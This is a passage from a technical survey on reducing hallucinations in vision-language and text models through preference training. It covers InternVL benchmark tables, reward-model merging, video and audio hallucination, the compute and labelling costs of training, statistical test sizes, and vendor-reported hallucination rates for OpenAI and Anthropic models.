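| 8B | 49.0 / 51.4 | +2.4 | +4.4 | −1.3 |
| 26B | 55.8 / 55.4 | −0.4 | +4.2 | −3.4 |
| 38B | 57.9 / 61.5 | +3.6 | +1.4 | −0.5 |
| 78B | 57.4 / 58.9 | +1.5 | +5.9 | −1.3 |

HallusionBench scores improved at six of the seven model sizes, by an average of 1.4 points across all seven. The gap to a perfect score grew by 1% at 26 billion parameters and shrank at the other sizes, by up to 9% at 38 billion. The improvement grows steadily with model size up to 8 billion parameters, then follows no pattern. If MPO changed the verdict on 15% of the benchmark's 1,129 questions, chance alone could produce a difference of about two points, so most of the individual changes could be due to chance.

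HallusionBench scores for the same model can vary between measurements by nearly as much as the average gain from MPO training. *InternVL3* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for the same InternVL2.5 models before MPO that differ from those in the release notes by up to 1.1 points.

The gains on MathVista averaged 4.5 points, more than three times those on HallusionBench, as expected given that the training data mostly concern reasoning. On MMMU, six of the seven models got slightly worse. MPO did avoid the drop on HallusionBench that LLaVA-1.5-7B showed under standard DPO and RLAIF-V. Perhaps the millions of pairs with checkable answers preserved the models' ability to read charts and figures, but nobody trained the same models only on the pairs with endings written without the image, so we don't know how much each kind of pair contributed.

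HallusionBench isn't the best test of those endings. Training on them should make a model less likely to add plausible objects to a description. Object HalBench and AMBER measure that tendency, but the release notes include no scores for either. The experiment also partly tests whether data from one model works for others, because InternVL2-8B wrote the open-ended pairs, which makes them off-policy, at least in origin, for all seven models. Collecting new descriptions and blind endings from each model might work better.

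### Size without extra feedback

Larger models do better on some hallucination tests even before preference training. The scores in the table below come from Zhu and colleagues. InternVL3 is the generation after InternVL2.5, and the InternVL3 models shown had gone through MPO.

| Parameters | HallusionBench: InternVL2.5 / InternVL3 | MMHal-Bench (0 to 6) | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 39.0 / 41.4 | 2.49 / 2.49 | 89.9 / 90.7 |
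| 2B | 42.6 / 42.5 | 2.94 / 3.26 | 90.6 / 89.6 |
| 8B | 50.1 / 49.9 | 3.65 / 3.61 | 90.6 / 91.1 |
| 26B | 55.0 / – | 3.70 / – | 90.6 / – |
| 38B | 56.8 / 57.1 | 3.71 / 3.77 | 90.7 / 90.6 |
| 78B | 57.4 / 59.1 | 3.89 / 3.85 | 90.8 / 90.3 |

The largest InternVL2.5 model scored 18.4 points higher than the smallest on HallusionBench, but only 0.9 points higher on POPE. POPE scores had little room to improve, since label errors would limit even a model that answered every question correctly to about 93%. On MMHal-Bench, most of the improvement came between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and the next tenfold increase in size added only 0.24 points.

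Some of these steps show which part of the model matters. The 2B and 8B versions of InternVL2.5 have the same encoder and language models from the same family. The 8B version scored 7.5 points higher on HallusionBench, although the 2B version had seen about three times as many tokens, according to Chen and colleagues' training figures. A better language model therefore seems to help on this test even when the encoder stays the same. From 8B to 26B the score rose by another 4.9 points, but both the language model and the encoder grew, the encoder from 0.3 to 5.5 billion parameters. From 38B to 78B the encoder stayed the same and the language model more than doubled in size, but the score rose by only 0.6 points.

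Scores for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL also level off as the model gets larger. On HallusionBench, it scored 46.3 at 3 billion parameters, 52.9 at 7 billion and 55.2 at 72 billion. The older Qwen2-VL-72B scored 58.1, so newer models don't always score higher. These scores are for finished models and don't separate the effect of feedback from that of the rest of training.

### Preference training in InternVL3

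Compared with InternVL2.5, InternVL3 used new pretraining, more supervised data and MPO at every size, but its hallucination scores hardly changed. Zhu and colleagues note slight declines on MMHal-Bench. InternVL2.5 with MPO scored higher on HallusionBench than InternVL3 at 2, 8 and 38 billion parameters, by more than four points at 38 billion.

InternVL3's comparison of models before and after MPO covers only reasoning, but it is still relevant here because it includes seven models trained on the same set of about 300,000 examples. The 8B, 38B and 78B models generated the answers in those examples after supervised fine-tuning. The scores are averages over seven tests of reasoning and mathematics with images.

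| Model | Before / after MPO | Gain | Wrote answers for the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 24.6 / 25.1 | +0.5 | no |
| InternVL3-2B | 30.7 / 32.4 | +1.7 | no |
| InternVL3-8B | 41.4 / 44.3 | +2.9 | yes |
| InternVL3-9B | 41.6 / 43.1 | +1.5 | no |
| InternVL3-14B | 46.2 / 49.9 | +3.7 | no |
| InternVL3-38B | 48.3 / 52.8 | +4.5 | yes |
| InternVL3-78B | 50.5 / 54.6 | +4.1 | yes |

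Larger models gained more points from MPO and also had a larger relative drop in errors, which was less than 1% for the smallest model and more than 8% for the two largest. TruthRL found the opposite pattern, with abstention training helping smaller text models more. The two results need not conflict, because TruthRL's gain came largely from abstaining, while MPO rewards right answers. A model can learn from right answers only if it sometimes produces them or can at least follow them.

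The source of the answers may also have affected the gains. The 8B and 9B models are almost the same size and had nearly the same score before MPO, but the 8B model, which had written some of the answers, gained almost twice as much. The 9B model has a language model from another family, which makes the other models' answers less like its own. However, the 14B model gained 3.7 points from answers it hadn't written. Its language model is from the same Qwen2.5 family as those of the three models that wrote them, so similarity between models may matter as much as authorship.

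None of these tests measures hallucination. They count a wrong answer to a geometry problem as the same error whether the model misread the diagram or got the arithmetic wrong. A model's score can therefore rise because its arithmetic improved, even if it invents as many objects as before.

### Text judgements in an image model

The image models above learned from judgements about images. Judgements about text are cheaper and far more plentiful, so it would be useful if they carried over to images. *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a reward model trained only on text can help judge answers about images.

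They used Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, an image model, and a text reward model with 8 billion parameters. Both descend from the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B, so their shared layers match one to one. That makes it possible to add up what each has learned since:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+\lambda\,(\theta_{\text{image}}-\theta_{\text{base}})+\lambda\,(\theta_{\text{reward}}-\theta_{\text{base}}).$$

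The $\theta$ are parameters, and $\lambda$ scales both sets of changes. (The paper's printed formula omits the base parameters.) The merged model keeps the image model's encoder and the reward model's final layer, which turns an answer into a score. The version that performed best at judging first applies DARE, a method that drops part of each set of changes and enlarges the rest to compensate.

Li and colleagues tested the result on VL-RewardBench, a deliberately hard set of answer pairs about images. They also tested how well it picked the best of eight answers to each question in TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs.

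| Judge | Hallucination pairs judged correctly | TextVQA accuracy, best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| random choice | 50.0% | 48.2% |
| image model, asked to judge | 38.4% | 46.4% |
| text reward model, without the image | 31.4% | 42.6% |
| text reward model with a written description of the image | 37.8% | 43.2% |
| simple average of both models | 52.3% | 54.7% |
| merged changes, with DARE | 61.7% | 58.8% |

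Without the image, the text reward model scored the hallucinated answer higher in more than two thirds of the pairs, presumably because it had learned to give high scores to detailed, confident text, and hallucinated descriptions are often both. Adding a written description of the image raised its accuracy by only six points, which is consistent with the modest results of LLaVA-RLHF, whose reward model was also given captions. Merging raised accuracy on these pairs to 61.7%. When Li and colleagues withheld the image from the merged model, its accuracy over the whole benchmark fell from 59.7% to 44.5%, so it was using the image. The merged model also outperformed a 90-billion-parameter image model on the full benchmark, so size alone doesn't make a model accurate at this task.

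The gain does not necessarily come from text judgements about truth. The image model gave its judgements as text, while the merged model has a layer built for scoring, and this difference may account for part of the improvement. The procedure also used some image feedback, because Li and colleagues chose the merging settings with 400 judgements of answers about images from RLAIF-V's training data.

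More importantly, the researchers used the merged judge to rank existing answers, not to train a model. On TextVQA, the answers it selected contained about a fifth fewer errors than randomly chosen ones. If a developer used the judge to label pairs as hard as those in VL-RewardBench, about 38% of the hallucination labels would favour the wrong answer. Most labels would still favour the true answer, but many training updates would cancel each other out.

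The InternVL family gives only a rough hint about whether text feedback changes what an image model itself writes. InternVL2.5 started from language models already trained as text assistants, while Zhu and colleagues started InternVL3 from base models without that training. If what a text assistant learns about accuracy carried over strongly to images, we might expect InternVL2.5 to have an advantage, and the scores show none. But InternVL3 also had better data and MPO, which could have hidden such an advantage. A clean test would add text-only preference training to one image model and change nothing else.

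### Image feedback and text skills

Training on images can damage what a model knows as text, but MPO did not have this effect on InternVL2-8B. The model averaged 62.1 on a group of text benchmarks before the training and 63.0 after it, although the preference data all involved images. The average covers accuracy on tests of general skills, so it does not show whether the model made fewer false statements when it lacked an answer.

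Zhu and colleagues compared InternVL3 with text-only chat models built on the same Qwen2.5 bases. On Natural Questions, InternVL3-8B answered 28.2% of questions correctly, against 17.9% for its text-only counterpart, and the 78B model answered 39.0%, against 23.8%. On TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, the 8B model did worse than its counterpart (51.5% against 55.8%) and the 78B model did about the same (74.7% against 74.0%). Training on images therefore does not have to reduce factual recall, at least when developers mix in text. About a quarter of InternVL3's pretraining data, some 50 billion tokens, was plain text, which probably contributed more to the improvement than the image feedback did.

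These tests give no credit for abstaining, so false answers could have increased along with the scores, as they did for Qwen under the plain reward in KARL's experiments.

### Video

A description of a video can name every object correctly and still be false. If a woman picks up a cup, drinks and puts it down, a model may describe her as putting it down before drinking. It may also report an event that never happened, merge two people into one, or miscount a repeated action. CHAIR and POPE cannot detect these errors because all the objects named are present. A judge that looks at single frames may miss them too.

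Some of these errors arise because the model never receives the evidence. InternVL2.5 and InternVL3 take a video as a series of still frames, typically 32 or 64 during InternVL2.5's training. If 64 frames are spread evenly over a ten-minute video, they are more than nine seconds apart, which is long enough for a glass to fall and break unseen. Frames are also coarser than photographs, because the models can split a single large image into many tiles of 256 tokens each but give a video frame only one tile. Feedback cannot restore what the frames leave out, but it can teach the model to say less about what happened between them.

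The InternVL results show that size helps with understanding video. On Video-MME, a general video question test, InternVL3 scored 51.0 at 1 billion parameters, 66.3 at 8 billion, and 72.7 at both 38 and 78 billion. (Zhu and colleagues reported the best result from four frame counts, which raises all the scores a little.) These scores measure accuracy, not hallucination rate, and there are none from before MPO. The subjects they list for the preference data are image questions, science, charts, mathematics, and reading text and documents, but not video. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of feedback on video, and gives no direct evidence on whether feedback about still images reduces errors about order.

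Fine-tuning on feedback about single images may not reduce a model's errors about the order of events in video. Those preference pairs contain no information about time, so a model can fit them without using the order of frames. One possible remedy, based on the idea behind mDPO, is to train the model to give a description a higher probability when the frames are in their true order than when they are reversed. A model that ignored the order could not learn to do this. The training would have to use only descriptions that depend on order. "A man in a red shirt stands in a kitchen" is true in both directions, so training the model to give it a lower probability for the reversed frames would teach it something false.

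A before-and-after test would need questions about events that didn't occur and pairs of events in the wrong order, and it would need to let the model answer that the video doesn't show the answer. Otherwise, a model that had become more cautious would look no better than one that guessed.

### Sound

Models that take sound as input can report noises that aren't in the recording. Given a clip of a dog with its mouth open, a model may describe barking even if the soundtrack contains only music. It has inferred the sound from the picture, just as an image model infers a fork from a plate. Such models can also attribute a voice to the wrong person, mistake one word for another, or place a sound before the event that caused it.

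InternVL receives video as frames, without the soundtrack. Subtitles can supply the spoken words, and adding them raised InternVL3-78B's score on Video-MME from 72.7 to 75.7 and the 1B version's from 51.0 to 53.0. But subtitles of speech rarely mention a siren or a slammed door, so if a user asks about background sounds, the only safe reply is that the model can't tell. Because the model has no sound to use more carefully, the feedback it needs is closer to the abstention training of text models than to the corrections in RLHF-V.

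For a model that processes sound, a developer could adapt MPO's method of generating rejected endings without the image. The model would describe a clip with its soundtrack, then write a new second half of the description from the pictures alone. This rejected ending would tend to include sounds guessed from the scene. As with images, some of those guesses would be right, because a dog with an open mouth is often barking. The more closely sound and picture usually agree, the noisier the labels would be. A judge model would also have to process the audio, because a transcript leaves out most sounds other than speech.

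The InternVL experiments included no training or test of this sort, so their gains on still images can't be used to estimate how much feedback would reduce invented sounds.

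## Compute and data cost as models grow

The computation and memory needed to train on feedback grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Judging an answer takes about the same amount of work whichever model wrote it, but a better model makes fewer errors, so developers have to judge more of its answers to find each error.

### Operations per token

When a model processes a token, it uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass, which calculates the probabilities of the next token, therefore takes about $2N$ operations per token for a model with $N$ parameters. The backward pass, which calculates how to change the parameters, takes about twice as many, according to *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025). Training on one token therefore takes about $6N$ operations.

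DPO also runs the frozen reference model over every answer, which adds $2N$. Reinforcement learning adds another $2N$ per token for writing the answers, and often the cost of a judge. For $T$ answer tokens and a judge with $N_J$ parameters that reads $T_J$ tokens, the totals are

$$C_{\text{DPO}}=8NT,\qquad C_{\text{RL}}=10NT+2N_J T_J .$$

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the compute for reinforcement learning in the same way and gives $8N$ per token without a reference model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that this rises to $12N$ if a separate pass recalculates the probabilities the model assigned to its answers when it generated them. *sGPO* (2026) also gives about $12N$, because of software overheads.

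The formulas assume short prompts, a reference model as large as the policy, and a single pass over the data. They leave out the computation for comparing tokens in the attention layers, which is small for answers of a few hundred tokens. They also assume the chips can hold all intermediate results for the backward pass. Developers often save memory by recomputing those results, which adds about $2N$.

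If each answer is 400 tokens long, a set of 45,000 preference pairs, the number used in F-DPO, contains 36 million tokens. A reinforcement learning run might use 80,000 sampled answers of 500 tokens each and a 32-billion-parameter judge that reads 4,000 tokens per answer.

| Operations | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pass | $2.3\times10^{18}$ | $2.0\times10^{19}$ |
| Reinforcement learning, without the judge | $3.2\times10^{18}$ | $2.8\times10^{19}$ |
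| 32B judge | $2.0\times10^{19}$ | $2.0\times10^{19}$ |

Nvidia's H100, a GPU commonly used for training, can perform about $10^{15}$ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If training uses 40% of that capacity, the DPO pass takes 1.6 GPU-hours for the 8B model and 14 for the 70B model. Chaduvula and colleagues made three passes over their data, which would triple these times.

A 32B judge accounts for 86% of the operations in reinforcement learning when the policy has 8 billion parameters, and 42% when it has 70 billion. The policy and the judge use equal compute when the policy has about 51 billion parameters. This comparison favours large models if a 32B judge can still find their errors. A 70B judge would more than double the compute used for judging.

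Chen and colleagues' training runs for Binary RAR were larger than this example, typically 2,000 steps with 16 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, or 256,000 answers. Their judge read eight 512-token passages with each answer, which is close to the 4,000 tokens assumed above. In their version of claim-by-claim checking, the judge reads four 256-token passages for every claim, or about 31,000 tokens for a biography with 30 claims.

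### Memory, adapters and mixture-of-experts models

A model can be too large for the memory of the available chips even when training it takes a manageable number of operations. In a common set-up for full fine-tuning, each parameter takes 16 bytes: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy and the optimizer's two running averages. A 16-bit reference model adds 2 bytes per parameter.

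Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces this by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the model uses

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. If $d=k=4096$ and $r=16$, the two small matrices have about 131,000 parameters and $W$ has 16.8 million. Only the small matrices need gradients and optimizer data. DPO also needs no second copy of the model, since switching off the adapters restores the reference model. QLoRA goes further by storing the frozen weights in 4 bits each.

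| Memory, with the reference model | 8B | 70B | 671B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 144 GB | 1,260 GB | 12,100 GB |
| LoRA, 16-bit weights | 17 GB | 146 GB | 1,400 GB |
| LoRA, 4-bit weights | 5 GB | 41 GB | 390 GB |

The LoRA rows assume that the adapters have 0.5% as many parameters as the model. The table leaves out memory for the intermediate results of training, which grows with the length of the text. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so full fine-tuning of a 70B model needs at least 16 of them, while QLoRA may fit on one. Chaduvula and colleagues trained all their models, up to 14 billion parameters, with 4-bit QLoRA on at most four A40 or A100 GPUs. Their results show that training only adapters can substantially change a model's measured hallucination rate.

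LoRA saves less computation than memory. The backward pass no longer computes gradients for the frozen weights, which lowers DPO's computation from $8N$ to about $6N$ per token, but recomputing intermediate results cancels that saving.

The last column of the table is for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides many of its layers into blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. In the compute formulas, $N$ is the number of active parameters, so the DPO pass takes about $1.1\times10^{19}$ operations, roughly half as many as for an ordinary 70B model. Memory depends on all 671 billion, because the model may send the next token to any of the experts.

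Training can also take longer than the number of active parameters suggests. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes the same stage of reinforcement learning on an ordinary 8B model and on a 30B mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters. By the formula, the second model should have needed about three eighths as much compute, but it took 33 GPU-hours, compared with 11 for the 8B model.

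### Images and video

An image adds tokens to the prompt. The training loss excludes them, but the answer depends on them, so the forward and backward passes still process them. InternVL uses 256 tokens for each image tile. With six tiles and a 400-token answer, a DPO pair takes nearly five times as much compute as a text pair with the same answers. A 64-frame video has about 16,400 tokens and takes 42 times as much compute as text. At that length, attention adds roughly another quarter to the total for a typical 8B model, and running the encoder takes additional compute.

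For the 45,000 pairs above, using 64-frame videos would increase DPO training from 1.6 to about 67 GPU-hours at 8 billion parameters, and from 14 to about 590 at 70 billion, even excluding the extra attention computation. Developers could save almost half of this compute by processing the video once for both answers. Some image methods need more passes than standard DPO. For example, mDPO evaluates the preferred answer a second time with a cropped image, so it processes three combinations of image and answer instead of two.

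The number of preference pairs affects compute just as much. *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen et al., 2024) describes the roughly three million pairs used for MPO. At the average lengths it reports, the answers total about 1.9 billion tokens. One pass of DPO over the text alone would take about 85 GPU-hours for an 8B model and 830 for a 78B model. Adding a single 256-token tile per image would nearly double both figures.

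### Reported runs and prices

Under the formulas, DPO should take about 2.7 times as long as supervised fine-tuning, because it processes two answers at $8N$ per token instead of one at $6N$. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), three passes of DPO with LoRA took about 32.6 hours on one H100 and supervised fine-tuning took 11.0, a ratio of 3.0. GRPO took about 80 hours on two to four H100s, or five to ten times as many GPU-hours as DPO.

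The formulas work less well for reinforcement learning, mainly because writing answers uses the chips inefficiently. A model can process a finished answer all at once, but it has to write a new one token by token, reading its weights from memory each time. Writing accounts for only a fifth of the $10N$ operations, but in the second stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* it took 81% of the time per step for the 8B model. Answers from the mixture-of-experts model averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384 and left the other chips idle.

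*Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports the total compute for single training runs on four H200 GPUs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B took about 240 GPU-hours and Qwen3-VL-8B about 288. Training the text-only Qwen3-8B on multi-step tasks also took about 288, so long text can require as much compute as images.

GPU rental prices have risen this year. H100 rental rose from just under $2 an hour in January to close to $3 in August, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news report. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius set its prices from 1 October at $4.50 for an H100 and $5.40 for an H200. H200 rents have risen 160% since January, according to data in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

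At $3 to $4.50 an hour, the single DPO pass would cost $5 to $7 for the 8B model and $42 to $63 for the 70B model. The reinforcement learning runs on image models would cost about $1,300 to $1,600 at Nebius's H200 price.

Training a complete assistant costs far more. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports the GPU-hours used to train Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. For the Instruct version, which answers directly, the final training stages took about 4,200 GPU-hours at 7 billion parameters and 7,100 at 32 billion. For the Think version, which reasons first, DPO and reinforcement learning took about 10,000 GPU-hours at the smaller size and 97,000 at the larger. The larger model has 4.6 times as many parameters, but GPU-hours rose by a factor of 1.7 for Instruct and nearly 10 for Think. Training length and the amount of text the model generates can therefore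 affect GPU-hours more than model size does. At the H100 prices above, 97,000 GPU-hours cost about $290,000 to $440,000.

Developers also spend compute on runs they discard. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its team ran each stage several times to find good settings, and that instability took up at least a day of a five-day reinforcement learning run. *CantoneseLLM v2* reports 2,472 GPU-hours for its main reinforcement learning stage, including 775 for failed attempts. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) used 2,078 GPU-hours on Qwen3-8B and 3,423 on Qwen3-14B to compare settings on one dataset. The ranking of settings varied with model size, so developers can't always save compute by tuning a small model and using the same settings for a large one.

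### The cost of judgements

Human judgements can cost more than the training they support. Min and colleagues estimated that having people check 6,500 biographies fact by fact would cost $26,000, or $4 each. At that price, checking both answers in each of 45,000 pairs would cost $360,000.

Choosing the better of two answers takes less time than correcting one, since a correction requires the annotator to find each error and write the right version. Wen and colleagues allowed their raters three minutes to check an answer. If comparing two answers takes twice as long and labour costs $20 an hour, the 10,000 comparisons behind LLaVA-RLHF's reward model would take 1,000 hours and cost $20,000. At ten minutes each, RLHF-V's 1,400 corrections would take about 230 hours and cost about $4,700. Yu and colleagues trained RLHF-V in less than an hour on eight A100s.

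Yu and colleagues' data also suggest that corrections can be cheaper than comparisons. In their experiment, 200 corrections worked about as well as 2,200 comparisons, so the corrections would cost less unless each took more than eleven times as long as a comparison.

Automated checks cost much less. Under the same assumptions, a 32B judge that reads 4,000 tokens needs 0.64 seconds of H100 time, which costs less than a tenth of a cent, so checking 90,000 answers would cost about $72. Retrieving the evidence costs extra, but Chen and colleagues did this once per prompt and reused the pages for every answer. They also dropped prompts for which they found fewer than three documents, so the method saves money partly by avoiding obscure subjects.

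For images, the compute needed to produce training data depends on how the labels are made. On one reasoning dataset, MPO's method, in which the model finishes a half-written description without seeing the image, used 571 tokens per preference pair. RLAIF-V's method, which splits answers into claims and checks each one, used 993. Wang and colleagues compared the two by training InternVL2-8B on RLAIF-V's data and on a copy whose rejected answers came from MPO's method. The hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 18.4% to 7.3% with RLAIF-V's rejected answers and to 7.6% with MPO's. On MMHal-Bench, it fell from 40.6% to 32.3% and 31.3%, respectively.

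These results show that rejected answers produced with less compute work about as well. Both datasets used preferred answers that RLAIF-V's claim-by-claim check had already selected, so the results don't show whether the whole lower-compute method works as well.

On-policy training needs new judgements for each model, because the labels must be for that model's own answers. Correcting 1,400 answers from each of seven model sizes would take 9,800 corrections. With automated labels, the added computation is moderate. For their DPO comparison, Chen and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt and kept the two that differed most in accuracy. For a model with $N$ parameters, generating eight answers at $2N$ operations per token takes as much computation as training on two at $8N$. Creating new on-policy pairs therefore doubles the model's computation, not counting the judge's.

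### Fewer errors to learn from

Before F-DPO, 42.4% of Qwen3-8B's answers contained hallucinations, so about one answer in 2.4 could be used as an example of an error. Qwen2.5-14B's rate fell from 7.2% before F-DPO to 0.8% after it, or one answer in 125. F-DPO's data contains 20,000 true–false pairs, and the table shows the cost of finding that many errors at $4.50 per GPU-hour for the judge and $4 per answer for people.

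| Error rate | Answers to check | 32B judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.4% | 47,000 | $38 | $190,000 |
| 7.2% | 278,000 | $220 | $1.1 million |
| 0.8% | 2.5 million | $2,000 | $10 million |

The judge still looks affordable in the last row, but its labels would be much worse. Suppose it catches 90% of false answers and wrongly flags 2% of true ones. If the model gets 42.4% of its answers wrong, 97% of the flagged answers are false. If it gets 0.8% wrong, only 27% are, because the true answers flagged by mistake outnumber the false ones caught. Training on those labels would mostly teach the model to avoid correct statements. A model that makes fewer errors therefore needs a more accurate judge as well as more answers.

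GRPO has a similar problem with groups of answers that all earn the same reward. *Divergent Paths* (2026), which trains agents to complete tasks, drops such groups before the update. This avoids the computation of training on them, but the model still has to generate them. If a model makes an error 2% of the time on every question, 85% of its groups of eight answers contain no error. It has to generate 6.7 groups on average for each useful one, which roughly doubles the policy's operations per useful token and increases the judge's work almost sevenfold.

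Developers can reduce the compute and data they need by choosing prompts on which the model often fails. Before training, *sGPO* samples eight answers to every prompt in a separate pass, which uses a sixth as much compute per token as training. Such a pass could identify prompts that draw both true and false answers from the model. F-DPO avoids this search by inserting off-policy errors.

Using fewer pairs is another option, which Chaduvula and colleagues tested with F-DPO. When they trained Qwen2.5-14B on half of their data, its hallucination rate was 1.2%, the same as with all the data in that experiment. With a quarter of the data, the rate was 5.0%. They describe this smaller set as nearly as good because the average factuality score fell by only 5%, but the model hallucinated about four times as often. Removing the 10,000 pairs in which both answers were false raised the rate from 0.8%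 to 2.4% for Qwen2.5-14B but lowered it from 8.2% to 6.2% for Qwen2-7B.

### Larger tests for better models

Rare errors also make improvement harder to detect. Suppose one group of answers comes from the untrained model, with error rate $p_1$, and an equally large group comes from the trained model, with error rate $p_2$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

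$$n=\frac{7.85\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

answers. The constant is $(1.96+0.84)^2$, from the significance level and the chance of detection.

| Halving of the error rate | Answers per group | Cost of checking both groups at $4 an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 20% | 80 | $640 |
| 10% to 5% | 430 | $3,400 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,300 | $18,400 |
| 0.8% to 0.4% | 5,800 | $46,400 |

When hallucination rates are low, the test needs $n \approx 47/p_1$ questions, so halving the starting rate $p_1$ doubles the number needed. MMHal-Bench has 96 questions, which is just enough to detect a drop from 40% to 20%, but it would usually miss a drop from 10% to 5%.

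Testing both models on the same questions reduces the number needed, because differences in difficulty cancel out. If training cut the error rate from 2% to 1% without introducing new errors, about 800 questions would be enough to detect the change. Harder questions also reduce the number needed because they raise the starting error rate, but the results may not apply to ordinary use.

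## Proprietary systems: what their makers report and what outsiders can test

The most capable models in commercial use are mostly proprietary, and only their makers can compare them before and after feedback training. Outsiders can measure how often a finished model gives false answers, but they usually don't know how many parameters it has, what feedback its developers used, or what else changed since the previous version.

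### What developers report

In April 2025 OpenAI released its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini with a system card, a document that reports test results. One of the tests was PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. The older o1 hallucinated on 16% of the questions and had an accuracy of 47%. The corresponding figures were 33% and 59% for o3, and 48% and 36% for o4-mini.

If both figures are shares of all questions, o1 gave neither a right nor a false answer to 37% of them, and o3 to only 8%. Of the answers attempted, 25% were false for o1, 36% for o3 and 57% for o4-mini. Much of the doubling in false answers from o1 to o3 therefore came from answering more questions. OpenAI similarly explained that o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong, and that o4-mini is a smaller model that knows less. All three had gone through reinforcement learning for reasoning, so the comparison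 cannot show how much that training contributed.

By contrast, OpenAI's more recent *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's new default model produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. On difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, it made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims. Both figures come from internal evaluations, and the announcement does not give the starting rates, the number of prompts or how often the models abstained.

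The first figure is the drop in the number of false claims, but the new model also writes shorter answers. Suppose the old model made 100 claims, ten of them false, and the new one makes 70. A 52.5% drop leaves 4.75 false claims, so the error rate falls from 10% to 6.8%, a relative reduction of only 32%. The actual change in length isn't public.

The second figure has a selection problem because users flag answers that are wrong. If a model gets a question wrong three times in ten, asking the same model again after a flagged error would give a right answer seven times in ten. OpenAI may have removed this effect by rerunning GPT-5.3 Instant on the same conversations. Even then, if the flagged errors came from GPT-5.3 Instant or a close relative, the set would contain many of that model's particular weaknesses and so favour a new model.

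OpenAI does not name the training method behind either improvement. The same update changed how the model decides when to search the web, so some of the gain may come from looking up facts. OpenAI also reports better analysis of photographs, but does not give a rate of visual hallucination.

OpenAI came closer to isolating the effect of feedback with older models. It reported InstructGPT's results beside those of the underlying GPT-3 models. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. The pretrained GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and RLHF improved it considerably. On multiple-choice exam questions, however, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points after this training. Feedback thus helped a very large model avoid well-known misconceptions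 but made its confidence a worse guide to when it should abstain. The post-training combined several kinds of data, and OpenAI did not report the effect of truthfulness labels alone.

### HalluHard: rates within model families

Independent testers can at least compare models from the same maker and generation. For *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model then asked two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the tested model had to cite a source for its factual claims.

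For the first three subjects, a judge built on GPT-5-mini checked up to five claims per answer. It searched the web, opened the cited sources, including PDFs, and marked a claim as hallucinated if the source was wrong or did not support the claim. Because the number of claims is fixed, writing shorter answers does little to improve a model's score. For programming, the judge marked a whole answer as hallucinated if it contained an invented package, import or function call.

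These rates are much higher than the share of claims that are false, because a true statement with the wrong citation also counts. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 family models have reached about 1% on LongFact, a test about well-documented topics. The judge agreed with two human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while the annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. That check covered only ten answers with about 120 claims.

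| Model | Average | Law | Programming | Medicine | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | 77.3% | 71.0% | 95.3% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.9% | 63.5% | 54.7% | 92.7% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 52.8% | 50.3% | 92.8% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 64.8% | 46.9% | 41.2% | 83.8% | 87.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% | 67.1% | 62.5% | 95.7% | 92.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6% | 51.8% | 37.2% | 86.1% | 87.3% |
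| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 44.8% | 25.7% | 85.6% | 84.0% |

The average rate falls at each step up in both families, by 16% from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5 and by 25% from Claude Haiku to Claude Opus. Fan and colleagues describe the GPT-5 reduction as consistent across subjects, although the rate for medicine did not fall between GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Most of the improvement is in law and programming. Even the best of these models failed on more than 80% of claims about research papers, where half of the questions drew on papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

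OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of these models, so the order from small to large is based on how the companies market them. The GPT-5 comparison also depends on the version of GPT-5 used. The smaller models have only one row each, at their default reasoning settings. The reduction from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5 with reasoning is 24%.

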